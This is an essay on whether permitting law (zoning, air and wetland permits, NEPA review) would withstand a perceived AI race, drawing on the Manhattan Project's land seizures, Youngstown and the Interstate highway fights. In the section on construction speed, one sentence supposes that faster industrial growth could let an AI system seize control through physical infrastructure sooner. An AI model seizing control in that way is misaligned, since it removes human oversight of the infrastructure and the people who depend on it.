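# Do permitting laws hold when leaders believe they are in an AI race?

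## What legal friction is and how a race could weaken it

Legal friction is the power that ordinary law gives regulators, courts, local governments and landowners to delay or block construction. In the United States, a company that wants to build a data center, a power plant or a chip factory needs permission from several governments. A county decides what can be built on the land, a state agency decides what can be released into the air and rivers, and a federal agency may have to study the environmental effects before it approves the project. Neighbors and environmental groups can sue over many of these decisions.

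The most capable AI systems run on very large numbers of chips, which need buildings and electricity, so AI depends on construction. People who want AI to move more slowly might therefore see permitting law as an existing brake. But this legal friction may not hold under race pressure, which is decision-makers' belief, true or not, that a rival may gain a decisive lead if they are slower. When President Trump signed a law to speed up federal permits on 3 December 2026, he presented it as a way to compete with China, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Yet 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier, according to polling in Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026).

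### One data center and its permits

Imagine a developer who wants to put a 500-megawatt data center on private farmland, with its own gas plant next door.

The developer first needs permission to use the land, probably through a rezoning or a conditional use permit from the county board, and then needs permits for building, grading, noise and traffic. According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), whether a data center gets built depends first on community support and then on state and local zoning, siting and permits. A rezoning is a political vote, and a board can refuse one largely because the neighbors dislike the project. It can also adopt a moratorium, a temporary ban on new permits or construction. If the board approves the rezoning, nearby landowners can argue in state court that it skipped a hearing or ignored its own land-use plan. If the board refuses, the developer can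 sue, though judges tend to defer to elected boards. In some states, voters can overturn a rezoning by referendum.

The gas plant's turbines are large enough that they would normally count as a major source of air pollution, so the plant would need one permit before construction starts and another to operate. The permits are required under the federal Clean Air Act, but in most places a state agency issues them. The agency can refuse or demand costlier pollution controls, and opponents can appeal to a state board or a court. Regulators also increasingly treat data centers' backup diesel generators much like major sources, according to an overview of data-center permitting on the legal site Mondaq. The construction permit is the one that delays projects, and in May 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed letting developers break ground without waiting for it.

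More agencies get involved when a project affects water. The state may have to approve the withdrawal and discharge of cooling water. A developer who wants to fill a wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Small fills come under a quick general permit, and larger ones need an individual permit. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed the December law, calculated in *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* that the law quadruples the size limit for the general permit, to two acres. The state can block the Corps permit, because it must first certify that the project meets its water-quality requirements. Congress tightened the rules for that certification in 2026. It still let the state judge which conditions a project needs, according to a summary of the bill's November changes by ENR and EPW Democrats, the Democratic members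 of the two Senate committees that negotiated it.

A data center with its own gas plant will usually still want a grid connection, if only as backup. The utility has to find the capacity, and a state commission sets the terms of service. Consumer advocates and other large customers can contest those terms, first before the commission and then in court. The December law recognizes that states may make service conditional on the data center securing new generation or accepting limits on how much power it draws, as the law firm Sheppard explained in *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026). The plant also needs gas. If that requires a new interstate pipeline, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve it, and opponents along the route can object.

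The best-known permitting law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. It covers a private project only if a federal agency has a decision to make, such as whether to lease federal land or issue an individual wetland permit. A developer who avoids federal land and wetlands may therefore face no NEPA review. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, notes that a developer who wins federal approval may still need state or local approval.

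These approvals belong to different governments, and the power to change the rules is just as scattered:

| Approval | Who can refuse or delay it | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | County board or city council, sometimes voters | Local government, state legislature |
| Air permits | Usually a state agency | EPA and Congress for the federal minimum, states for anything stricter |
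| Wetland permit | Army Corps, and the state through its certification | Army Corps and EPA in part, Congress |
| Grid service | Utility, state commission | State for retail service, FERC for interstate transmission |
| NEPA review | The federal agency with a decision to make, and courts | President and agencies for procedure, Congress for the Act |

A president acting alone can change only some of what this table lists. He can tell agencies to hurry and to rewrite their own procedures, as the 2025 executive orders on data centers did, and he can offer federal land, but he cannot change local zoning. Congress can do more if it has the votes, including preemption, which is federal law displacing state or local law. The split between federal and local authority was visible on the day of the signing ceremony, when Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia, who had voted against the bill, noted in FOX 5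 DC's *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* that several counties around Washington had already moved toward moratoriums or tighter limits on data centers.

### How NEPA review works

Much of the political fight over permits is about NEPA. Suppose the imaginary developer moves the project to federal land. The agency that manages the land must now decide whether to grant a lease, and it first determines how much study that decision needs. It may find that a categorical exclusion applies, meaning that it has already declared that this class of action needs no study. Otherwise it writes a short study called an environmental assessment, which ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in the conclusion that the project needs a longer study, the environmental impact statement. The longer study compares the project with alternatives, including doing nothing, and the public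 can comment on a draft.

The agency then decides, and may approve a project that its own study shows to be harmful. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* repeats a common description of NEPA, "look-before-you-leap", and adds that the law does not dictate how the government uses its findings. Because NEPA contains no veto, the friction comes from the time the study takes and from lawsuits alleging that the agency did the study badly.

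Since 2023, Congress has given agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two to finish an environmental impact statement. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), signed in December 2026, adds more deadlines. *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews*, in National Law Review, describes the version that senators introduced in September. It gives an agency 60 days to check that an application is complete and another 60 to choose the level of study. Once an impact statement is finished, the remaining federal permits are due within 90 or 120 days. Together, these deadlines allow about two years and eight months for a project that needs the full statement, if the agencies use all their time and miss no deadline.

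Lawsuits can take longer than the study. The House Natural Resources Committee (2024) reported that litigation over impact statements took an average of 4.2 years to resolve. The committee was arguing for reform, and its average covers only projects that ended up in court, so it is a poor guide to the typical project. It does show what a determined opponent could achieve. Under the old rules, anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" had six years to sue, as the lawyer David Bookbinder explained in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a memo attacking the bill. A judge who found a fault could cancel the approval or issue an injunction to stop the project.

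BAAJA cuts the time limit to 150 days and generally requires challengers to have raised their point during the public comment period. A judge who finds a NEPA violation will typically order remand without vacatur, which sends the approval back to the agency for correction but leaves it in force, so the builders can continue. Opponents can also object outside the courts. KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* reports that three residents of Boulder City, Nevada, and an environmental group won a stay against a data center on federal land from the Interior Department's appeals board.

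### Why the speed of building might matter

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the strongest claim for the importance of construction speed. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI-directed robots build factories that build more robots. Forethought expects this loop to start after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research, and to run more slowly at first, because factories take longer to build than software takes to copy. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. With today's physical technology but abundant AI labor to direct it, Forethought guesses that the first doublings might take about a year each, and that later ones could be far quicker. A country that led in this process might soon have a decisive economic and military advantage. Faster growth would also mean that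 an AI system could seize control through physical infrastructure sooner, and it would supply more energy and computing power for AI. If capacity doubled every year, a country that skipped a two-year permit review would have four times the capacity of one that waited for it. This calculation is crude, since no government would put every factory through a full impact statement, and Forethought calls its paper a rough research note. Still, a leader who believed Forethought's account would find permits hard to tolerate.

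None of this establishes that slower construction makes AI safer. Delay gives people time, but they may not use it well. It doesn't stop chips that are already running or keep researchers from improving software, and a developer blocked in one state can try another state or country. Davidson and MacAskill, two Forethought researchers, discuss in the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, even after losing the race to build human-level AI. If they do, legal friction only in democracies could let a less careful government take the lead. Whether that is likely is a separate argument. The historical record can show whether legal friction slowed construction under pressure, which is a narrower question and easier to check.

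### Four ways friction can give way

Emergency suspension can remove friction. An official declares an emergency and a rule stops applying, often under a power the legislature granted long before. This can be very fast because nobody has to pass a new law. In principle the rule returns when the emergency ends, but anything built in the meantime will remain.

Congress can also pass an exemption, which frees a named project or class of projects from a rule that otherwise stays in force. The 2023 law that raised the federal debt ceiling did this for the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a 303-mile gas line from West Virginia to Virginia. It approved the pipeline by name, as reported in Roll Call's *Debt measure alters environmental law, but less than GOP hoped* (2023). Other pipelines still had to get their permits.

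General narrowing changes the rule for everyone, usually with no end date. The same 2023 law also did some of this by setting one-year and two-year limits and tightening the definition of federal actions that require a study. The Biden White House accepted those changes partly because they left courts the power to issue injunctions. A later law, BAAJA, restricted that power.

The last way is weak enforcement, where the rule stays on the books but officials do not apply it or courts cannot stop those who break it. Bookbinder argues that BAAJA makes what is left of NEPA "unenforceable". That is a little too strong, since a court can still order the agency to repair its study, with a limit of 180 days in the September text, and a violation of some other federal law can still support an injunction. But he is mostly right about speed, because construction can continue while the agency repairs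 its study.

These can overlap, as they do in BAAJA, and it is easy to miss the quieter ones by looking only for dramatic suspensions.

### Five questions for every case

American governments have built in a hurry many times since 1940, under quite different laws. To compare those episodes with the AI build-out, each needs the same questions:

1. Did comparable friction exist? A project that went up before there was any environmental review cannot show whether review survives pressure.
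2. Did leaders believe in a race? What counts is what they thought at the time, even if the rival turned out to be far behind.
3. What was removed, and by whom? A president suspending a federal rule is weaker evidence about zoning than a state legislature overriding its own counties.
4. What held? Some rules may stay in place because nobody with the power to remove them wanted to, and others because the people in a hurry had no such power.
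5. Did the exception end when the pressure did? The rule and the permits issued without it can part ways here. BAAJA lets federal agencies revoke a project's permits only in narrow circumstances, so a later government could restore the old standards and still have to live with the approvals granted in the meantime.

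## 1940 to 1946: the Manhattan Project and wartime powers over land and materials

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves. Most of the money went into construction. The two largest sites were Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where plants separated uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium. Groves needed land, materials and electricity quickly. Congress had already given the executive branch most of the powers he would use, without knowing that anyone was planning an atomic bomb.

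### The legal tools

In July 1940, before the United States entered the war, a law authorized the Secretary of War to build and operate military plants. On 18 December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the First War Powers Act let the president free war agencies from the ordinary rules on government contracts, such as advertising for bids. Roosevelt used that power in Executive Order 9001. The Manhattan District, the Army unit that ran the project, reported in its 1947 internal history of the Tennessee land purchase that the Under Secretary of War delegated some of that power to Groves in September 1942.

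The Second War Powers Act of 27 March 1942 let the federal government take private land faster. The government already had the power of eminent domain, which lets it take land if it pays compensation, and it used this power through court cases called condemnations. A 1931 law had sped up these cases by letting the government take title as soon as it deposited its own estimate of the price with the court. The 1942 Act went further by letting the Secretary of War take possession on the day he filed the petition, before the land had been appraised. The court's main remaining task was to determine just compensation, as the federal judge Bowen (1942) noted in *United States v. 23.263 Acres of Land*, an early case under the Act.

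The government could take a farmer's land before settling the price. Its appraisers valued each tract, and its negotiators offered the owner that amount. If the owner refused, the government filed a declaration of taking under the 1931 law and deposited the money. The owner could withdraw up to 85 or 90% of the deposit, depending on the state of the title, and still ask a jury for more. An owner who objected to the plant's location had practically nothing to argue in court.

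The bomb project also had to compete for materials with other urgent programs, such as synthetic rubber and escort ships, so urgency could not settle who got them first. The War Production Board, a civilian agency, ranked war programs so that those with higher ratings got scarce steel and copper first. The ordinary top ratings ran from AA-4 up to AA-1, with AAA reserved for emergencies. The bomb project started at AA-3 because the Army kept the higher ratings for essential weapons and equipment. In September 1942 Groves asked the Board's chairman, Donald Nelson, for authority to issue AAA ratings himself, and Nelson agreed only after Groves threatened to go to the president. AAA was too drastic for everyday orders, and Groves did not win a routine AA-1 rating until July 1944. Copper was so scarce that he borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make electrical conductors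 for Oak Ridge.

Because of secrecy, most people who might have objected to the project did not know enough about it to do so. The first money for land came from a general Army appropriation, and the War Department did not brief House leaders until February 1944 or Senate leaders until June. Even the Bonneville Power Administration, which sold electricity from dams on the Columbia River, knew little. In January 1943 it received a request to supply a "mystery load" at Hanford, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. The local newspaper, the Pasco Herald, could not tell its readers what the Hanford plant was for until August 1945, according to *Hanford's Role in the Manhattan Project* (WSU Press, 2011).

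### Hanford from petition to reactor

Groves wanted a thinly populated site with plenty of water and power and no main railroad or highway running through it. In late December 1942 Colonel Franklin Matthias flew over three farming communities on the Columbia with two engineers from DuPont, the chemical company that would build and run the plant. They agreed that they had found the place. Events then moved quickly:

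| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 January 1943 | Army engineers finish the site report |
| 8 February 1943 | The Secretary of War orders the land purchase |
| 23 February 1943 | The government files its petition, and a federal judge grants possession the same day |
| 6 March 1943 | Residents receive letters telling them to leave |
| 5 July 1943 | The Army orders out everyone still on the land it is buying |
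| 27 August 1943 | Workers break ground for the first reactor's cooling plant |
| 7 October 1943 | The first compensation trial begins |
| 26 September 1944 | The first reactor goes critical, meaning that its chain reaction sustains itself |
| 31 December 1946 | 237 compensation cases are still open |

The reactor started less than 21 months after the site report. Under current law, a federal agency can spend longer than that on one environmental impact statement.

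The Hanford site covered about 428,000 acres, according to the Manhattan District's volume on it. The Army planned to buy about 127,000 acres, lease 189,000 and restrict the use of another 41,000. The government already owned the rest. The land belonged to nearly 2,000 owners, though only about 1,500 people lived there. The first petition covered 193,833 acres. *Basic Data on Hanford Engineer Works* (1943), by the Office of the Chief of Engineers, explains that the Army filed it before negotiating because it wanted immediate possession of the whole block.

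Residents had very different amounts of time to leave. The March letters gave them 30 days, according to Schroeder's *Displacement at Hanford*. One resident, Walt Grisham, remembered having 28 days and having to sell livestock and machinery at poor prices, in an interview quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Civilian Displacement* (2017). The Army then decided that owners outside the construction area could stay until November to harvest their crops, partly because the country was short of food. In July, after its security officers had begun to worry about crop thefts and the number of people moving around the site, the Army reversed that decision and gave the remaining residents two days. Prisoners from a federal penitentiary brought in much of the harvest. The Army also barred Native American tribes from land they had used for generations, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*.

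The Army could also use military orders, separate from the condemnation case, to remove people who remained. The Nuclear Museum's *World War II along the Columbia River* reproduces a notice ordering Paul Bruggemann to leave by 30 September 1943. The notice relied on a proclamation by the Western Defense Command, the military headquarters for the West Coast, which had declared the area a total exclusion zone.

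### What landowners could still win

The farmers organized almost at once through Hanford's two irrigation districts, which already gave their members an association and a law firm. The Army secured its first tract on 10 March 1943, and the districts' lawyer was at the project office the next day. Secrecy made the Army's position worse because, without an official explanation, people believed that the government was taking their farms for DuPont's private benefit. The Manhattan District's historians later conceded that a short statement about a war plant might have prevented the rumor.

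The complaints reached Washington in June 1943, when the administration was worried about food shortages. At a Cabinet meeting on 17 June, Roosevelt asked whether the plant could move to another site. Groves told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that no other site would work as well, and Stimson reassured the president, according to *Hanford Site Acquisition*, from the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). The same day, Stimson telephoned Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating waste in war contracts and had asked about the plant. Stimson told him that it was part of an important secret project, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. Local opposition probably came closest to changing the project that day.

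In the first months, the Army settled with farmers on about 108 tracts a month. Matthias preferred to settle out of court because time mattered more to the project than money, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In the October trials, juries awarded owners far more than the government's appraisals, and often more than the owners had asked for. Other owners saw that they could do better by waiting, and for the next six months the Army settled fewer than seven tracts a month.

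In March 1944, Groves reported in *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington* (1944) that owners had received final payment for only 110 of 1,203 condemned tracts. He wanted more judges for the district. He also wanted juries to stop visiting the land before valuing it, because every visit brought outsiders into a secret site. A month later, the War and Justice Departments agreed that negotiators could pay up to 20% above the highest appraisal for farmland, and settlements recovered to about 75 a month.

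In October 1944 Norman Littell, the assistant attorney general in charge of the government's land cases, told the court that the Army's appraisals contained basic errors. He asked it to schedule no more trials until his staff had revalued the remaining tracts. Roosevelt removed him in November after a wider quarrel between Littell and the Attorney General. In 1955 a federal appeals court was still dealing with the Richland Irrigation District's claim.

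None of this delayed the reactors or cost much by the project's standards. The Army put the final cost of Hanford's land at about $5.1 million, close to its first estimate, while building the plant cost more than $300 million.

Oak Ridge had gone through the same process a few months earlier. The government filed for 56,200 acres on 6 October 1942, took possession the next day and asked the first owners to leave by 15 November. About 3,000 people eventually lost their homes. But the judge's order let owners keep using land that the Army did not yet need, and either side could bring disputes about this back to court.

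Tennessee law also provided for a "jury of view", five people who inspected the land and proposed a price before any trial. For one tract, the Army had deposited $7,037. The jury of view awarded $7,250, and a trial jury then awarded $20,082. After five such cases, the government stopped using the jury of view because the two sides were too far apart for its awards to settle the cases.

Congress investigated the prices the Army paid for land in Tennessee, though the congressmen involved did not know what the Army was building there. On 11 and 12 August 1943, a subcommittee of the House Military Affairs Committee heard owners complain that the Army had appraised their farms at half their value and that some negotiators had used fraud to get signatures. The subcommittee made ten recommendations, including payment for lost crops and more attention to the cost of relocating. The War Department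 conceded very little in its answers, admitting one case of misrepresentation and arguing that paying relocation costs would require a new law.

The Army's own account of these complaints needs some caution. Groves commissioned the internal history in late 1944, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents. The land volumes defend the Army at nearly every point, though some of the figures are less flattering. A second group of appraisers, which included local men, raised the Tennessee valuations by about 15%, and final payments were about 11.5% higher than the raised valuations.

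Local governments also had some bargaining power. Knox and Anderson counties stopped maintaining two bridges near Oak Ridge when the Army closed the area to ordinary traffic. The Chief of Engineers' office refused on principle to pay for them, but Groves wanted to keep the counties cooperative and told his staff to reach a deal. The deal paid Knox County $25,000 for the first year.

The requirement to pay a fair price held throughout. The Fifth Amendment guarantees just compensation, so neither Groves nor Congress could simply abolish it. The requirement was also easy for the project to meet, because a jury could increase the amount the government had to pay but could not stop construction. It is unknown what would have happened if a jury had been able to stop a reactor.

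### The race with Germany

American leaders believed they were racing Germany. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists in the United States knew how capable their former colleagues were. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official report (Smyth, 1945), recounts that Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, had to decide in December 1941 whether bombs could be ready for use in the war. Bush thought the chance good enough to justify an all-out effort. *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones, 1985), states that by early 1943 the country was engaged in "what was believed to be a desperate race with Germany".

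The belief was mistaken. The German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and had handed the research to civilians. The Americans did not know this, and in 1943 Groves helped set up the Alsos mission, a group of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for German nuclear research. In late November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a leading German physicist, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, had left behind in Strasbourg. They showed that the Germans were still doing small-scale experiments. By then Hanford's first reactor had been running for two months, and the Germans had not built a working one.

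The American project did not slow down. At Oak Ridge, the Army was still condemning land for a security strip in March 1945. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, left when he learned that Germany was no longer a threat, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Japan was still fighting, the plants were nearly finished, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Fear of Germany helps explain why the project started in such a hurry, but not why it kept its powers after that fear had gone.

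### Limits of the comparison

Hanford is weak evidence that permits disappear when a race begins, because there were almost no permits to remove. NEPA came 27 years after Groves chose the site, and the federal air and wetland permits that a large plant would need today did not exist either. Opponents had no general law that let them challenge an agency's decision for being badly reasoned. The project paid for studies of how radiation might affect fish in the Columbia but kept them secret, so nobody outside the project could use them to argue for a different design.

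The Manhattan Project also had advantages that an AI company lacks. The government owned the site and was the only customer, and the country was fighting a declared war with millions of people in uniform. A company that wants to build a data center must usually find a willing seller, and it cannot keep the building secret from the county board. The project shows how fast a state at war can build when few laws protect objectors, but it is weak evidence of whether modern permitting laws hold when leaders only fear falling behind.

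The comparison holds in one respect. Hanford's landowners could still go to court, and they often won, but by then they could no longer delay construction. Under BAAJA, opponents who win a NEPA case will usually be in the same position. The number of lawsuits, or even of victories, is therefore a poor measure of friction, and a better one is whether anyone can still delay construction.

### The rules that returned and the land that did not

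Congress began restoring ordinary procedure soon after the war. The Administrative Procedure Act, signed on 11 June 1946, generally required agencies to publish proposed rules and take public comments, and it let people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to overturn it. Plaintiffs still bring most NEPA lawsuits under the Act. It exempted military functions from the rulemaking requirements and largely excluded wartime powers that were due to expire.

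Less than two months later, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which put the bomb program under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also created a joint committee of Congress to oversee the commission, so some elected members would now know what the program was doing, though most of the program's work remained secret. The commission took over at the start of 1947 without interrupting production, according to an early commission report held by OSTI.

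Congress let the Second War Powers Act lapse after the war, but the 1931 law on declarations of taking stayed in force, and fast condemnation continued. In August 1952, during the Korean War, the commission chose a site in Ohio for another uranium plant. According to PORTS Virtual Museum's *Land Acquisition Procedure*, the government filed to condemn every tract at the same time to keep speculators from driving up prices.

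The Army returned very little of the Hanford land quickly. By the end of 1946 it had marked ten tracts for disposal, about 546 acres in all, and had disposed of two of them, about 39 acres.

Hanford's pollution has lasted even longer. The site released most of its radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947, when operators were processing fuel in a hurry with few filters. It kept making plutonium for the Cold War until the late 1980s, so the wartime rush caused only part of the pollution. About 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste went into 177 underground tanks, some of which have leaked. The Department of Energy expects the remaining cleanup to cost more than $300 billion and take decades.

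People who lived downwind could not object to the releases at the time because the government kept them secret until 1986. More than 3,000 of these people joined a lawsuit that began in 1991, according to Undark's *Book Review The Hanford Plaintiffs* (2020). Juries heard the cases of only six plaintiffs before the litigation ended in 2015.

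## 1952 to 1971: the Interstate highways, built in the name of defense and then resisted

Congress had given Groves his powers over land and materials by statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over the country's steel mills without such a statute. The United Steelworkers had announced a strike, and Truman feared that a steel shortage would hurt the war effort. He had a legal alternative in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which let him force strikers back to work for 80 days, as Teaching American History notes in its introduction to the case. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, and many people saw it as anti-labor.

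The steel companies sued. According to Milestone Documents' analysis, the government's lawyer told the trial judge that courts could not control the president's power in an emergency. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president's power must come from the Constitution or from Congress, and that neither had authorized the seizure. The steelworkers then struck for more than seven weeks during the war.

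Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that later courts have relied on more than the majority's. Jackson divided presidential actions into three categories:

- The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized what he is doing.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on circumstances.
- His power is weakest when he acts against the express or implied will of Congress. He can then rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away.

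Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could seize private property, and Truman had not followed any of them. An order telling agencies to ignore the Clean Air Act would probably fall in the same category, unless the president could point to an emergency power in a statute. Youngstown is therefore good evidence that a president cannot suspend permitting law alone, even in wartime, but it does not restrain Congress, which could have authorized the seizure.

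The ruling is also less firm than the vote suggests. Only two of the six justices in the majority insisted on specific authority for a seizure, according to Louis Fisher's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a reference entry on the case, and the three dissenters thought the emergency justified it. A president might have won in a similar emergency on which Congress had been silent.

### The 1956 Act

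President Eisenhower asked Congress for legislation to build his highways. In the *Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956*, Congress declared the early completion of the Interstate system "essential to the national interest" and renamed it the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways. It wanted the states to finish in about thirteen years, and it authorized just under $25 billion for the work.

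The plan covered 41,000 miles. Federal and state officials had settled most of the general routes in the 1940s and early 1950s, and each state then chose the exact line, subject to federal approval. The federal government paid 90% of the cost, and up to about 95% in some western states with a lot of federal land. States used this money to buy land and build, and they could use eminent domain against owners who refused to sell. According to *Infrastructure Costs* (Brooks and Liscow, 2021), the most detailed study of the system's cost, an approved route had no fixed spending limit as long as Congress kept providing funds.

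Congress did include one protection for people in a highway's path. A state planning a federally funded highway through or around a town had to certify that it had held or offered a public hearing and had considered the economic effects of the location.

A case from Reno, Nevada, shows how little the law on highway hearings required of officials. The state advertised its hearing in two newspapers, and 30,000 households and businesses received a pamphlet with a map of the possible routes. Forty-five witnesses spoke at the hearing on 26 November 1957, and some warned that the freeway would remove between 300 and 400 buildings and damage the hotel trade. The federal Bureau of Public Roads approved the route the following September. A group of taxpayers sued, arguing that the hearing should have worked like a trial, in which officials had to decide on the evidence. The Supreme Court of Nevada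 rejected this argument in *Linnecke v. Department of Highways* (1960), holding that Congress had only meant residents to learn about the plans and express their views. The court added that even a defective hearing would be a matter between the state and the federal bureau.

### Defense, traffic and jobs

Supporters argued that the highways would serve defense because people could use them to leave target cities quickly in an atomic attack, according to GovInfo's *Anniversary of the Federal Highway Act of 1956* (2016). Federal planners had already cited military needs in 1939, long before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

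But those planners had also cited peacetime traffic, and their president, Franklin Roosevelt, was interested in superhighways partly because building them would create jobs, according to DocsTeach's *National Interstate and Defense Highways Act*. Eisenhower wanted to raise and lower highway spending to steady the economy. His economic adviser Gabriel Hauge called this "the fundamental purpose of the plan in the initial instance", in a biography quoted by the Federal Highway Administration, though given his job he may have exaggerated the importance of economic motives.

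The way Congress divided the money is better evidence. In the first years, it distributed half by population and half by the existing formula for main roads, and it guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of the population-based share. It held the yearly sum at $2.2 billion for eight years and wanted every state to finish at the same time. Engineers had to design the roads for the traffic expected in 1975. A government that feared an attack within a few years would presumably have started with the roads out of the most likely targets. Defense was probably a real but secondary motive, and it gave politicians a respectable reason to support a program that brought money to every state.

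### The revolts in San Francisco and Nashville

The states began building quickly, and in cities they often built through poor and Black neighborhoods. By a widely repeated estimate from the US Department of Transportation, highway construction displaced more than 475,000 households, or over a million people, in the program's first two decades. Those who stayed nearby often suffered too. Broadstreet, a blog on historical political economy, describes research on Detroit that found neighborhoods declined in both the short and long run after a highway came through.

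San Francisco was the first large city to refuse planned freeways. In January 1959 its elected Board of Supervisors voted to oppose seven of the ten planned for the city. The vote mattered because California needed the city's agreement to close city streets for a freeway. In 1966 the supervisors rejected a revised route beside Golden Gate Park, although this meant giving up federal money. Construction of a waterfront freeway stopped partway, and the road stood unfinished until an earthquake damaged it in 1989 and the authorities tore it down.

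In North Nashville, a mostly Black part of the city, residents had no such power. Tennessee planned to run 3.6 miles of Interstate 40 through the neighborhood. The state had held its hearing in May 1957, but the notices it posted in post offices gave the wrong date. About thirty business owners, teachers, ministers and other residents sued in October 1967, five days before construction bids were due. They argued that the hearing had been inadequate and that the route discriminated against Black residents. By then the state had bought about 1,100 parcels, had only 25 left to buy, and had spent about $10 million.

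In *Nashville I-40 Steering Committee v. Ellington* (1968), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit agreed that the road would have "grave consequences" for the neighborhood and that officials had not studied them adequately, but it refused an injunction. The judges found no proof of intentional discrimination, held that the hearing had met the minimum requirements, and left the choice of route to the executive branch. They also quoted an earlier ruling that stopping a highway after a state had bought the land would be "chaotic". The state's quick land purchases had therefore weakened the residents' case before they filed it. The residents won a pause of a few weeks during their appeal, and Tennessee later built the road through the neighborhood.

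### Section 4(f) and Overton Park

Congress gave parks much stronger protection in the 1966 law that created the Department of Transportation. Under section 4(f), the Secretary of Transportation could not approve a highway through a public park unless there was "no feasible and prudent alternative". Even then, the project had to include all possible planning to reduce the harm. Congress made no exception for defense highways.

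The main test came from another part of Interstate 40, in Memphis, where Tennessee wanted to put six lanes through 342-acre Overton Park. Secretary John Volpe approved the route and design in November 1969. Residents and conservation groups sued under the new rule (Environmental Law Reporter, 1971). They argued that the road could go around the park or through a tunnel under it. They lost in the lower courts, including the Sixth Circuit, but in December 1970 the Supreme Court halted construction while it considered the case.

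The Court ruled for the residents on 2 March 1971. The government had argued that the Secretary could weigh harm to the park against cost and other considerations. The justices answered that a road through a park will almost always be cheaper and displace fewer people, because nobody lives there. If those advantages were enough to justify a route, section 4(f) would not protect parks. The Court held that officials could use a park only if every alternative had unusual problems.

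The justices also held that opponents could challenge the approval under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, because Congress had given judges "law to apply" (Environmental Law Reporter, summary of *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, 1971). Judges could not choose the route, but they had to examine the information the Secretary had when he decided, and could not rely on explanations government lawyers wrote afterwards. This part of the ruling applied far beyond parks, because the Act covers most federal agency decisions.

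The case went back to the department, and Volpe eventually refused to approve the park route. A trial judge found that refusal inadequate too, but the Sixth Circuit reversed him in April 1974, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Brinegar* (1974). Tennessee never built the road through the park.

The Nashville route had also destroyed a public park, but residents there had relied on the hearing requirement and the Constitution. Opponents in Memphis could rely on a statute that limited what officials could approve. Congress was slower to protect neighborhoods than parks. The amended text in the U.S. Code's *Public hearings* shows that by the end of 1970 Congress had extended the hearing rule to social and environmental effects, but officials still only had to consider them.

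### Why later miles cost more

Brooks and Liscow tested whether this growing public influence made highways more expensive. They call this influence "citizen voice", meaning the new laws, court rulings and citizens' movements that let people affect government decisions directly. They collected each state's yearly spending on new Interstates and matched it to the miles that opened. In 2016 dollars, an average mile cost $8.5 million in 1958 to 1963 and about $16 million more by the mid-1980s, roughly three times as much. The rise became statistically clear only from 1970. Wiebe (2025), in *Infrastructure costs*, reran the analysis with the original code and found that the results held up.

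Builders had not simply left the hardest miles until last. The increase was almost the same after Brooks and Liscow adjusted for slopes, water and population density. To look for other causes, they compared the average mile before 1970 with the average mile afterwards. For each possible cause, they multiplied its change between the two periods by its relationship with cost before 1970. If incomes rose by a certain amount, for example, the method estimates how much more a mile would have cost if income had kept its earlier relationship with cost. These are the shares of the increase that each cause could account for, once terrain and population are taken into account:

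| Possible cause | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Construction workers' wages | 0.3% |
| Family income | 31% |
| Home values | 51% |
| Income and home values together | 53% |
| Land-use lawsuits | 38% |
| Income, home values and lawsuits together | 65% |

The shares overlap, so they cannot be added. Lawsuits account for 38% when considered alone, but adding them to income and home values raises the total by only 12 percentage points. Brooks and Liscow's introduction gives the share for lawsuits as about a quarter, which does not match their results section. They also measure lawsuits indirectly, by counting court cases in each state that contain the phrase "land use", and many of those cases had nothing to do with highways.

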